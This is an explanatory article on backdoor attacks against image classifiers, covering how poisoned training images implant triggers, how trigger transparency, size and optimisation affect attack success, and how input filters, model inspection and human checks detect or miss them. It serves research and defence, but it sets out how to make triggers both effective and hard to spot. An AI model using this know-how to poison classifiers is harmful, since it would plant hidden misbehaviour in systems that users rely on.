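# Backdoor Triggers in Image Classifiers: Transparency, Image Space and Feature Space

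## Backdoor triggers and the defences that screen inputs

A backdoor attack tampers with an image classifier so that it works normally on ordinary images but gives an answer chosen by the attacker whenever an image carries a particular mark, called the trigger. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a set of road signs. Developers train it by adjusting a large number of numerical weights until its answers match the labels on a large set of example images. Most users rely on others for part of this work, by downloading labelled images, renting training from a cloud provider or starting from a published model, and an attacker can insert a backdoor at any of these points.

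A trigger's designer must decide how visible to make it and whether to define it by specific pixels, such as a patch in one corner, or by a more abstract property of the image, such as its style. Both decisions affect how often the attack works and which people or defences are likely to notice it.

### How a classifier learns a backdoor

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. A classifier receives each image as a list of 784 brightness values, one per pixel. The trigger was an opaque pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner or, in the simplest version, a single bright pixel there. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner was dark in every clean image, so that no ordinary digit would set off the backdoor.

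To insert the backdoor, they copied randomly chosen training images, added the trigger to the copies and gave each copy the label they wanted the finished model to produce. They then put the copies in the training set and retrained the network without changing its design. In some runs, they had to adjust the training settings before the network converged.

The backdoor forms because training looks for weights that make the total error over all examples small. Suppose the copies show the digit 1 and carry the label 5. Their strokes point to 1, and thousands of clean 1s confirm that reading. The bright corner is the one thing the mislabelled copies share and the clean images lack, so the weights that fit both groups are weights that go by the strokes when the corner is dark and override them when it is bright. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, a software platform for comparing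 attacks and defences, write the attacker's aim as a single quantity to minimise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\ell(f(x\oplus r),\,t)+\lambda\,\ell(f(x),\,y)\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image and $y$ its true label, $x\oplus r$ is the same image with the trigger $r$ added, $t$ is the attacker's target class, $f$ is the model and $\ell$ measures its error. The first term is small when the model assigns triggered images to $t$, the second is small when it still classifies clean images correctly, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

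Researchers report two numbers for an attack. Clean accuracy is the share of clean test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the target class. Gu and colleagues ran the single-pixel attack 90 times, once for every ordered pair of different digits. The attack success rate never fell below 99.91%. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, which classified 99.5% of digits correctly, so a user who tests such a model only on clean images has no reason to reject it. If the evaluator leaves images of the target class in the test, even a clean model has an attack success rate of about 10% on a balanced ten-class dataset, so a rate near 10% means that the attack failed.

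The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger. Gu and colleagues reported success with triggered images making up 10% of the training set, and later attacks have succeeded with far fewer. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) repeated the patch attack on ResNet18, a widely used network, with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, or about 150 of the 50,000 training images, the attack success rate was 100% and clean accuracy was 94.7%, the same as for the clean model. But on Imagenette, which has larger images, the same poisoning rate gave an attack success rate of 86.7%, and reaching 100% took a poisoning rate of 5%.

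### Layers and the latent representation

Between the pixels and the answer, a classifier computes a series of intermediate results, layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by weights, adds an offset and applies a simple non-linear function:

$$a_i=\phi(w_i a_{i-1}+b_i)$$

The numbers in $a_i$ are the layer's activations. In a convolutional network, the type used in the BadNets experiments, the early layers apply small filters across the whole image. These filters respond to local patterns such as edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine the responses to detect more complex shapes. The MNIST network turns its 784 pixel values into 512 activations just before the final layer, which converts them into ten class probabilities. The vector of 512 activations is the image's latent representation. It is the final layer's only input, so a trigger can affect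 the class probabilities only by changing this vector.

A trigger that covers very few pixels can leave traces inside the network. In the MNIST models, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters dedicated to recognising the trigger. They then trained backdoored detectors on photographs of US traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as one of the triggers. They found no such first-layer filters in these detectors, which they thought was partly because the signs appeared at many sizes and angles. But in the last convolutional layer, three groups of neurons were active if and only if the trigger was present.

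### Dirty labels and clean labels

BadNets is a dirty-label attack, meaning that the poisoned images carry wrong labels. A person who sees a 1 labelled as a 5 will notice the error, and this weakness motivated *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019). The paper explains that an attack is ineffective if it keeps every label correct simply by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. The model can recognise a correctly labelled 5 by its strokes, so it learns to rely little on the patch. Clean-label attacks that work therefore also alter the poisoned images, with small calculated perturbations or a generative model, to make their natural features less useful in training.

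According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks need higher poisoning rates and still succeed less often. The figures from Tajalli and colleagues mostly support this. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, a clean-label attack called Narcissus succeeded on 98.9% of triggered images on CIFAR-10, but only 33.1% on CIFAR-100 and 13.6% on Imagenette. At the same rate, the dirty-label patch succeeded on at least 86.7% on each of their four datasets. An attacker confined to the target class also cannot poison more than 1% of the CIFAR-100 training set, because each class makes up only that share. However, clean-label poisoning removes the mismatch between image and label, which simple label checks can expose, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025).

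### What the attacker is able to change

Which triggers are possible depends on the attacker's access. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes control of the training data from control of the model, and treats control of the labels separately. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, also distinguish attackers who only supply data from those who also run the training.

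An attacker who can only poison the training data must choose a trigger in advance, and the model must learn it from a small number of images during the victim's ordinary training. A fixed patch suits this situation well. An attacker who runs the training has more freedom, because they can adjust the trigger and the weights together. Wu and colleagues place WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, in this second group. Results for such triggers do not necessarily apply to an attacker who can only add images to someone else's dataset.

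An attacker who can edit the weights directly can strengthen a backdoor further. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored traffic-sign model to recognise Swedish signs, as a hypothetical user might. The backdoor partly survived, with accuracy of 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. When they multiplied the weights feeding the trigger-detecting neurons by 20 before handing the model over, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. More recent attacks can work without poisoned images. One of these, DFBA, writes the backdoor into a single channel of each layer. Tajalli and colleagues found that it succeeded on 100% of triggered images in all four datasets they tested.

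The attacker must also get the trigger into the input image when the model is in use. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test inputs. This is easy with an uploaded file, because the attacker can set every pixel exactly. It is harder with a camera, because a physical trigger has to work despite changes in angle, distance and light. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that the attack can work outside the dataset, but one photograph is little evidence of how often it does.

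### Four classes of defence

Pang and colleagues sort defences by what the defender does with an incoming image or a finished model.

| Class | What the defender works on | Result | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input reformation | Each incoming image | An altered image, with no verdict on whether it carried a trigger | During use |
| Input filtering | Each incoming image, usually together with the model's response to it | A verdict on the image | During use |
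| Model sanitization | The model, usually with some clean images | A modified model, with no verdict on whether it had a backdoor | Before use |
| Model inspection | The model, usually with some clean images | A verdict on the model, often with a reconstruction of the trigger | Before use |

Input reformation relies on the trigger being more fragile than the picture around it. For example, shrinking an image and enlarging it again may spoil a trigger patch but leave a cat recognisable. Input filtering needs a measurable difference between clean and triggered images. STRIP blends the input with other pictures and checks the model's predictions for this difference, while Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures check the latent representations.

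The other two classes of defence, sanitization and inspection, do not examine the suspect image, but the choice of trigger can still affect them. Fine-pruning, a sanitization method, removes neurons that clean images rarely activate and then retrains the model on clean data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Pang and colleagues, it lowered the success rate of BadNets by 82.9 points, from 93.3%, and clean accuracy by 0.2 points. It lowered the success rate of IMC, an attack that optimises trigger and model together, by only 26.9 points. Neural Cleanse, an inspection method, searches for the smallest change that would make the model assign images from all other classes to a given class, since a backdoor makes that change abnormally small. It gave BadNets an anomaly score of 3.08 and IMC a score of 1.66, where a score above 2 marks an outlier. The search took about half an hour per model, compared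 with 0.18 seconds per image for STRIP.

Pang and colleagues assume a user who receives a finished model, so the scheme leaves out defenders who clean the training set. Wu and colleagues include them, along with defenders who change the training procedure so that the backdoor does not form. Some methods, such as Activation Clustering, can either sort a training set or check a new input.

### Measuring a filter

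A filter can err by passing a triggered image or flagging a clean one. Its true positive rate is the share of triggered images that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Both rates are needed to judge a filter, since one that flags every image has a true positive rate of 100%. Most filters compute a score and compare it with a threshold, and a stricter threshold raises both rates. To compare filters fairly, researchers often fix the false positive rate and report the resulting true positive rate.

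Pang and colleagues tested input filters on opaque triggers, with the false positive rate set at 5%. STRIP flagged 99% of the images triggered by IMC but only 7% of those triggered by BadNets, where flagging at random would have caught 5%. NEO, a filter that covers parts of the image in turn to see whether the prediction changes, caught 29% in both cases. STRIP's result on BadNets suggests that a trigger any person would notice can get past a particular filter in a particular set-up. This fits poorly with the usual account, which Tajalli and colleagues repeat, that visible patches are easy to spot by eye or by this kind of screening.

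When triggered images are rare, even a filter with good detection rates can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one image in a thousand carries a trigger. Out of 100,000 images, a filter with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 5% catches 99 of the 100 triggered images but also stops 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is genuine.

### Who looks at the image, and when

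A person checking the training data sees images next to their labels and can compare many examples of a class, so wrong labels matter most here. The volume of images makes checking difficult. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, a random sample of 1,000 images contains about three triggered ones. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* considers a more efficient process, where an automatic method picks out unusual examples and a person inspects those. If the attacker edited the weights directly, there may be nothing in the training data to find.

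When a classifier is in use, a person sees a single image, without a training label and usually without a clean copy to compare it with. A motorist can notice a Post-it on a stop sign and not find it suspicious. Often nobody looks at the image, because it goes straight from a camera or an upload into the classifier.

The trigger need not be equally strong in training and in use. Tajalli and colleagues measured it separately in each and found that several attacks train on a fainter version than they later apply. With Narcissus on CIFAR-10, the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.06 in the training images and 0.19 in the test images. Someone who inspected only the training set would underestimate how visible the trigger is in use, so anyone who calls a trigger "invisible" has to specify whether they mean in the training images or the test images.

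An automatic filter can examine every image at either stage. It works from exact pixel values, so it can detect changes too small for a person to see. If its operator has access to the model, it can also use the activations. In the traffic-sign models, such a filter could have detected the activity of the neurons that responded only to the trigger, even when a passer-by saw only a stray piece of paper on the sign.

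## Trigger transparency and attack success

The simplest way to make a trigger less visible is to blend it into the image so that the original partly shows through. But a fainter trigger gives the classifier a weaker signal to learn from. The minimum opacity at which the backdoor still works depends on the trigger's size, the number of poisoned images and whether the attacker can fit the pattern to the model.

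### The blending formula

A blended trigger has three parts. The mask $m$ shows where the trigger goes, with a 1 for every pixel it covers and a 0 everywhere else. The pattern $p$ gives the brightness values of the trigger. The transparency $\tau$ is the share of the original pixel value that remains under the trigger. The triggered image is

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot[\tau x+(1-\tau)p]$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Outside the mask the image stays as it was. Inside the mask, each new value is a weighted average of the original pixel and the pattern.

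For example, a white trigger pattern might be blended into a pixel with the value 100, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If the transparency $\tau$ is 0, the trigger is opaque and the pixel becomes 255. If $\tau=0.8$, the pixel becomes $0.8\times100+0.2\times255=131$. If $\tau=1$, it stays at 100 and there is no trigger.

Subtracting the original image leaves only the change that the trigger makes:

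$$x'-x=(1-\tau)\,m\odot(p-x)$$

The change therefore depends on contrast as well as transparency. At $\tau=0.8$, a white pattern raises a black pixel by 51 but a pixel of value 250 by only 1. Even an opaque trigger changes nothing where it matches the background. In *SoK*, a systematic study of trigger characteristics, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) put opaque square patches on MNIST digits. They found that black patches in the corners rarely worked because the corners were already black, while white patches in the same places worked.

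### Two opposite uses of α

Most papers call the blending weight α, but they define it differently. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) blended pictures into photographs of faces and used α for the weight of the pattern, so their α is $1-\tau$. Their value of 0.2 therefore keeps 80% of the original image, but a reader who mistook it for the transparency would expect a much bolder pattern.

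Pang and colleagues call α the transparency, but their printed equation multiplies the pattern by α, which would make the pattern opaque at α = 1. Their experiments follow the opposite convention. They describe going from 0.8 to 0 as reducing transparency, and report a 90.0% success rate for BadNets at α = 0, where the printed equation would leave every image unchanged. The α in their results is therefore the same as $\tau$. The mask in their equation is also reversed, with a 1 for each pixel that the trigger leaves alone.

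### Eight attacks at increasing transparency

Pang and colleagues tested how trigger transparency affects eight attacks, using ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and a 3×3-pixel trigger. For each attack and setting, they made ten backdoored models and tested each on 100 triggered images. They limited the loss of clean accuracy to 3% so that no attack could succeed more often by ruining the model's ordinary performance.

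The success rates of most attacks fell sharply once trigger transparency passed 0.6. At 0.8, BadNets succeeded on 72.4% of triggered images, compared with 94.5% for an opaque trigger of the same size in a separate experiment. An attack that places the patch at random positions succeeded on only 11.5%, little better than chance with ten classes. But IMC and Latent Backdoor still succeeded every time. IMC optimises the trigger and the model together, while Latent Backdoor trains the model to give triggered images a latent representation close to the average for the target class.

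The researchers then repeated the test on other datasets, including a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection. The table also includes TrojanNN, which optimises the pattern before training the model.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 3×3, τ = 0.8 | CIFAR-100, 3×3, τ = 0.8 | ImageNet subset, 3×3, opaque | ImageNet subset, 7×7, τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4% | 64.5% | 90.0% | 11.4% |
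| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 89.8% | 95.2% | 11.6% |
| Latent Backdoor | 100% | 97.8% | 97.4% | 11.4% |
| IMC | 100% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.6% |

Pang and colleagues attribute the lower rates on CIFAR-100 to its larger number of classes. This cannot explain the collapse on the ImageNet subset, which has ten classes, like CIFAR-10. The subset's images are 224 by 224 pixels, while CIFAR-10's are 32 by 32. A 3-by-3 patch therefore covers about 0.9% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.02% of an ImageNet image, and even a 7-by-7 patch covers only 0.1% of the latter. The ImageNet photographs also contain more detail that could hide a faint signal, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of the patch's relative size.

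Small differences in success rate between the attacks deserve little weight. The study lists a success rate of 52.1% in one table and 79.2% in another for an attack that uses reflections as triggers, although the figures for the other attacks are identical in both. A discrepancy of this kind is much too small to explain the drop from 90.0% to 11.4% for BadNets.

### Fitting the pattern to the model

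If $w$ is the set of weights in one of the filters in the classifier's first layer, a trigger changes the filter's response by

$$w\cdot(x'-x)=(1-\tau)\,w\cdot[m\odot(p-x)]$$

At $\tau=0.8$, this change is one fifth as large as with an opaque trigger. When the pattern is fixed, training can compensate only by changing the weights, for instance by making them larger. Larger weights also amplify ordinary variation in the same pixels, such as a highlight or a patch of sky, which makes clean images harder to classify correctly.

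An attacker who can change the trigger's pattern can strengthen a filter's response without making the trigger more opaque. Suppose half the weights in a filter are +1 and half are −1, and the patch lies on a plain grey background. An all-white patch produces almost no response, because the positive and negative contributions cancel. A patch that is white under the positive weights and black under the negative ones produces a strong response at the same transparency. Joint optimisation goes further by adjusting the pattern and the weights to suit each other.

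Pang and colleagues tested the effect of optimising the trigger by comparing three versions of BadNets, in which the pattern was fixed, optimised before training, or optimised together with the model. At a transparency of 0.9, joint optimisation raised the attack success rate by over 60% compared with the fixed pattern. The three versions share the same basic attack, so comparing them gives better evidence for the effect of optimisation than comparing BadNets with IMC, which differ in other ways.

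Latent Backdoor works through the training objective instead. For triggered images, it replaces the usual classification error with

$$\Delta\big(g(x\oplus r),\,\phi_t\big)$$

where $g$ is the part of the model that computes the latent representation, $\phi_t$ is the average representation of the target class and $\Delta$ measures the difference between them. The usual objective exerts little pressure once the final layer gives the right answer with high confidence. This one continues to push until the whole representation resembles that of the target class, which may force the model to amplify a faint trigger more. Pang and colleagues offer the choice of objective as a possible reason for the attack's success on CIFAR-10. But it failed on the ImageNet subset at the same transparency, while IMC still reached 96.6%, so a latent objective does not reliably make up for a faint trigger.

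Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, also trained triggers together with the classifier. Their Backdoor Generating Network is a second neural network that turns random numbers into trigger patterns. In each round of training, the attacker adds new patterns to clean images at random locations and measures the classifier's errors on both clean and triggered images. Because the two networks train together, the generator finds patterns that the classifier can recognise. The researchers report success rates of about 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces.

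This result and the 11.5% that Pang and colleagues found for a randomly placed patch come from different conditions, so they may not conflict. Pang and colleagues' patch had $\tau=0.8$, while Salem and colleagues' basic formula for adding a trigger replaces the covered pixels completely, which means $\tau=0$. Salem and colleagues also report near-perfect success for a simpler attack that draws the trigger's pixel values at random, without optimisation. An attacker with an opaque trigger may therefore gain little from optimisation, even if the trigger's position varies. The BadNets comparison suggests that optimisation helps much more when the trigger is faint.

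Only an attacker who runs the training can use joint optimisation. Even the way triggered images enter the training affects how often an attack succeeds. BadNets succeeded 72.4% of the time when Pang and colleagues added some triggered images to every batch, the small group of images that a model processes at each training step. The rate was 59.3% when they shuffled the triggered images into the dataset, as would happen with ordinary data poisoning.

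An attacker who controls the training may still lose the backdoor if the user retrains the model later. In the same study, retraining all the layers reduced the success rate of BadNets from 72.4% to 30.4% and that of TrojanNN from 91.5% to 27.1%, while IMC still succeeded 88.7% of the time and Latent Backdoor 95.3%. Retraining only the final classifier made almost no difference to any of the four attacks.

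### Size, poisoning rate and transparency

An attacker can try to compensate for a faint trigger by making it larger, but this does not always work. For a given contrast, the total change to the image is proportional to the number of covered pixels multiplied by $1-\tau$. An opaque 3-by-3 patch has 9 pixels at full strength. A 7-by-7 patch at $\tau=0.8$ has 49 pixels at one fifth of full strength, equivalent to 9.8 pixels at full strength. Pang and colleagues used these two triggers on the ImageNet subset, and the success rate of BadNets fell from 90.0% with the first to 11.4% with the second, although the total change was about the same.

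A trigger that covers the whole image can work even at very high transparency. Chen and colleagues showed this with about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. They blended either a cartoon of Hello Kitty or a picture of random noise over entire faces, labeled these images as a chosen person and added them to the training set. The attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the target label a probability above 0.85, which is stricter than the usual test.

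| Pattern | τ in training | Poisoned images | Success at τ = 0.9 | Success at τ = 0.8 | Success at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 0.98 | 115 | 37.26% | 83.00% | Not reported |
| Cartoon | 0.98 | 577 | 92.96% | 99.89% | Not reported |
| Cartoon | 0.95 | 115 | 24.20% | 75.44% | Not reported |
| Cartoon | 0.95 | 577 | 83.69% | 99.61% | Not reported |
| Noise | 0.9 | 115 | 3.38% | 38.48% | 68.88% |
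| Noise | 0.9 | 577 | 27.96% | 85.92% | 99.87% |
| Noise | 0.8 | 115 | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% |
| Noise | 0.8 | 577 | 6.80% | 75.02% | 99.97% |

At $\tau=0.98$, the cartoon changes no pixel by more than about 5 on the scale of 255. With 115 such images, roughly 0.02% of the collection, the attack still succeeded 83% of the time when the attacker later used a stronger version of the cartoon. The cartoon also worked better than the noise at similar transparencies, so success does not depend only on the number of covered pixels. However, Chen and colleagues found the noise harder for a person to notice at the same transparency, so they could use more of it.

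More poisoned images raised the success rate in every row of their results, but lowered clean accuracy at the faintest setting. With 1,154 images at $\tau=0.98$, clean accuracy was 95.59%, compared with 97.83% for a model without a backdoor. With the same number at $\tau=0.95$, it was 97.22%. The drop is probably larger at 0.98 because those images are almost identical to ordinary photographs of other people, so to the model they resemble labelling errors.

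Abad and colleagues examined how the size of opaque patches and the poisoning rate affected attack success in more than 10,000 models. The patches measured 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width and height, and the poisoning rate ranged from 0.5% to 2%. They concluded that size mattered more. In one case, at a poisoning rate of 1%, enlarging the patch from 6% to 8% raised the success rate on a ResNet model from 40% to more than 90%. A higher poisoning rate could help a great deal with small patches but made little difference with large ones.

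Pang and colleagues reached a different conclusion about trigger size. On CIFAR-10 at a transparency of 0.8, enlarging the patch from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels raised the success rate of most attacks by less than 10%. Differences in the patch sizes tested may explain part of the disagreement. A 2-by-2 patch on CIFAR-10 already covers 0.4% of the image, while the patches of Abad and colleagues ranged from 0.16% to 0.64%.

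The training method also differed. Abad and colleagues started from models pretrained on ImageNet and kept most of the layers fixed. Such a model cannot develop new filters for a small patch, so the backdoor has to use whatever trace the patch leaves in the existing features. With AlexNet, an older network, the attack success rate was close to zero when they retrained only the last layer, and the backdoor began to form only after they retrained more layers. Pang and colleagues, whose attacker supplies the whole model, could also change the early layers.

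Fixed layers do not always make the attack harder. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment on VGG-Face, a face recognition model, and retrained only its last layer. The cartoon, blended at $\tau=0.95$ in training and 0.8 in use, needed 1,154 poisoned images to reach 92.70% attack success, whereas 230 had given 95.70% in the model they trained from scratch. But the noise pattern, blended at 0.8 in training and 0.5 in use, needed only 11 images to reach 99.86%. The existing features presumably responded strongly to noise because it looks unlike a face.

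The shape of the trigger can matter as much as its area. Pang and colleagues compared a 3-by-3 square with nine randomly scattered pixels, and found that scattering the pixels raised the success rate of BadNets from 72.4% to 97.6%. They suggest that an unrestricted shape gives the attack more room for optimisation. This explanation is doubtful for BadNets, which uses a fixed trigger instead of optimising it. The success rate of IMC, which does optimise its trigger, fell from 100% to 94.5%.

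Other subtle triggers also need more poisoned images. Abad and colleagues tested WaNet, the warping attack, and SSBA, which adds a faint perturbation computed for each image. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the best success rates were 50% for SSBA and 12% for WaNet. At 2%, they were 90% for SSBA and 59% for WaNet, compared with 99% for an opaque patch. Neither attack uses a blended pattern of this kind, so these figures do not measure the effect of transparency. They also come from models in which most layers were fixed, and WaNet was designed for an attacker who controls the training.

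### Faint in training, strong in use

Chen and colleagues set the trigger's transparency separately for training and inference, because an obvious trigger is riskier for the attacker in the training data than at inference. In every model they tested, a more opaque trigger at inference gave a higher success rate. When they submitted the pattern without a face underneath, the models always classified it as the target label.

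A simplified example with a single network unit shows why a model trained on a faint trigger can also respond to a stronger one. If the trigger raises the brightness of the pixels under it by 15 in the training images, the model can learn to activate the unit at any rise of at least 10, and a rise of 155 far exceeds that threshold. If the trigger always raises brightness by 155 in training, the model can separate triggered images from clean ones with a much higher threshold, and it may ignore a rise of 15.

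The noise results are consistent with this. With 1,154 poisoned images, a model trained at $\tau=0.9$ responded to 44.90% of triggers at that transparency, while a model trained with the stronger pattern, at $\tau=0.8$, responded to only 14.17% of the same faint triggers. When there are few poisoned images, the model learns a faint pattern less well. With 115 images and a strong test trigger ($\tau=0.5$), the model trained at $\tau=0.9$ responded to 68.88% of triggers and the model trained at $\tau=0.8$ responded to 97.43%. The cartoon results show no consistent trend, perhaps because the two training transparencies, 0.98 and 0.95, were so close together.

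An attack success rate can therefore mean very little without the trigger transparency at which it was measured. The noise model trained at $\tau=0.8$ with 577 poisoned images had a success rate of 6.80%, 75.02% or 99.97%, depending only on the strength of the trigger used. An evaluator who tested only the faintest trigger might conclude that the model was safe.

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* shows the same asymmetry with correctly labelled images. Its trigger was a black-and-white pattern of 3 by 3 pixels. The attack added a fixed amount, the amplitude, to each pixel where the pattern was white, subtracted it where the pattern was black, and clipped the results to the valid range. At an amplitude of 16, a pixel of value 100 becomes 116 or 84. At 255 it becomes pure white or black, as with an opaque patch. Unlike blending, this method changes every pixel under the pattern by the same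 amount, except where clipping limits the change.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used trigger amplitudes of 16, 32, 64 and 255, with the dog class as the target. The less visible triggers failed with 75 poisoned images but worked with 300, or 0.6% of the training set. With 300 images, the success rate rose as the amplitude increased from 16 to 64 but stayed about the same from 64 to 255, so the attacker gained almost nothing from making the trigger fully visible in training.

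The researchers next put the pattern in all four corners, because random cropping and flipping of the training images had made a single corner ineffective. They trained models for each target class with the faintest trigger, at amplitude 16, and tested them with both that trigger and the full-strength one. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength trigger succeeded essentially 100% of the time. A backdoor that seems weak when tested with the trigger from the training data may be fully reliable for an attacker who uses a stronger one.

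An attacker who uses a physical trigger often cannot choose how transparent it is during the attack, since real objects are usually opaque. Chen and colleagues blended glasses into training photographs at $\tau=0.8$ and tested the models with opaque glasses. For medium or large purple sunglasses, 57 faint training images were enough for a success rate above 90%. Black-framed reading glasses needed about ten times as many. With medium reading glasses, 115 faint images gave a success rate of only 22.13%, whereas 57 opaque ones had given about 90%. The researchers think the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the face, which again suggests that a trigger's size can make up for its faintness.

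All of these glasses were added digitally. To test real ones, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends in sunglasses and reading glasses, each from five angles. They found that training the backdoor required real photographs as well as images with faint digital glasses. For each test they trained with 20 photographs of four of the friends, plus up to 180 digitally edited images, and then tried the backdoor on the fifth. The sunglasses worked in every photograph of two of the friends with 40 poisoned images in total, but for the other three the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200. With reading glasses, the backdoor worked in at least one of each friend's five photographs (a success rate of at least 20%) after 80 poisoned images.

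## Whether people notice the trigger

Researchers use "stealthy" for at least three properties of a trigger. It may change the pixel values only slightly, it may be invisible to people, or it may be visible but look like an ordinary part of the scene, as a Post-it on a stop sign does. A trigger can have one of these properties without the others. One bright pixel on a black background is a tiny change, but anyone can see it. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel changes almost every pixel value, but few people would notice. Researchers can calculate the size of a change, but they have to ask people to find out whether it is noticeable or suspicious.

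### Measuring the size of the change

Most measures start by subtracting the original image $x$ from the triggered image $x'$, one value at a time. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a CIFAR-10 image has $n=32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ of them. With the values scaled to run from 0 to 1, three common measures are

$$L_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i}(x'_i-x_i)^2},\qquad L_\infty=\max_i|x'_i-x_i|,\qquad \text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

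where MSE, the mean squared error, is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(x'_i-x_i)^2$. $L_2$ is the overall size of the change, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, rises as the two images become more alike. An increase of 10 decibels means that the mean squared error is ten times smaller.

Suppose an attacker blends a white pattern into a uniform grey image of value 100, at a transparency of 0.8. Every covered value rises by 31, or 0.12 on the scaled range, so $L_\infty$ is 0.12 for both a 3-by-3 patch and an overlay that covers the whole image. $L_2$ is 0.63 for the patch, which changes 27 values, and 6.74 for the overlay, which changes all 3,072. The PSNR is 38.9 decibels for the patch and 18.3 for the overlay. The overlay is therefore the larger change by both $L_2$ and PSNR, but it only makes the plain grey image lighter, so a person who had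 not seen the original could not tell that it had been altered, whereas the patch leaves a pale square.

Two other measures are meant to come closer to human judgement. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images for brightness, contrast and the pattern of light and dark, and equals 1 when the images are identical. LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, passes both images through a network already trained on photographs and measures how far apart their activations are, so identical images score 0. Some researchers use LPIPS instead of testing with people. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), which constructs new triggers for existing backdoors, treats LPIPS values above 0.5 as generally perceptible and considers its own triggers, which score below 0.29, well within that limit.

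### Four triggers compared

Tajalli and colleagues calculated ten such measures for each of their attacks. The table gives four of these measures for CIFAR-10, including $L_1$, the sum of all the changes regardless of sign. Blend is the blended-picture attack, and BppAttack rounds the colour values to a coarser scale.

| Attack | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | PSNR (decibels) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 13.2 | 2.84 | 25.8 | 0.0044 |
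| Blend | 230 | 4.92 | 21.0 | 0.0483 |
| WaNet | 46.5 | 1.42 | 31.5 | 0.0043 |
| BppAttack | 24.6 | 0.525 | 40.5 | 0.0002 |

BadNets has the smallest total change of the four attacks but the largest single change, because a patch concentrates its effect on a few pixels. On CIFAR-10, its $L_\infty$ was 0.811, compared with 0.191 for Blend and 0.173 for WaNet. BppAttack's was probably about 0.0196, or five steps on the scale of 255, since that was its value on each of the other three datasets and its mean squared error on CIFAR-10 was almost identical. $L_1$ adds up the changes, so it is small when few pixels change. $L_2$ squares them first, which gives large changes more weight, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change alone. A researcher could therefore make BadNets look subtle or crude by choosing which norm to report.

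Blend comes last on all four measures in the table. Among the three fixed or warped triggers, it also has the lowest SSIM, at 0.784, compared with 0.956 for BadNets and 0.978 for WaNet. Its low $L_\infty$ of 0.191 follows from the blending formula. With pixel values between 0 and 1, blending cannot change any pixel by more than $1-\tau$, so this $L_\infty$ suggests a transparency $\tau$ of about 0.8.

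Image size also affects both $L_2$ and PSNR, so neither allows a simple comparison between attacks on images of different sizes. DFBA, which writes a backdoor directly into the weights, uses a patch of fixed size. Its $L_2$ was about 3.0 on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, whose images Tajalli and colleagues reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. But its PSNR rose from 25.3 decibels on CIFAR-10 to 33.1 on Imagenette, because the same change was averaged over about six times as many pixels. With Blend, which covers the whole image, $L_2$ rose from 4.92 to 13.8 while PSNR fell only from 21.0 to 20.0.

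Averaging over many images can make PSNR and mean squared error rank attacks differently, although the two must agree when comparing single images because PSNR is calculated from mean squared error. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, measured 20 attacks, half of them backdoor attacks and half evasion attacks, which alter an image to fool a normally trained model. One evasion attack, SmoothFool, had a higher average squared error than another, FGSM (65.3 against 59.2, on the scale of 255), but a better average PSNR (34.4 decibels against 30.4). SmoothFool probably altered a few images heavily, which would raise the average error a great deal but lower the average PSNR only a little. Those few badly damaged images may matter more than the average to a person checking images.

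### Asking people to find the trigger

The most widely copied human test comes from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*. They picked 25 pictures from GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, made a triggered version of each and mixed the two sets. Forty people first learned how the attack worked and what to look for, then judged whether each of the 50 pictures was genuine, which gave 2,000 answers per attack. The fooling rate is the share of wrong answers on triggered and genuine pictures alike, so guessing would give 50%.

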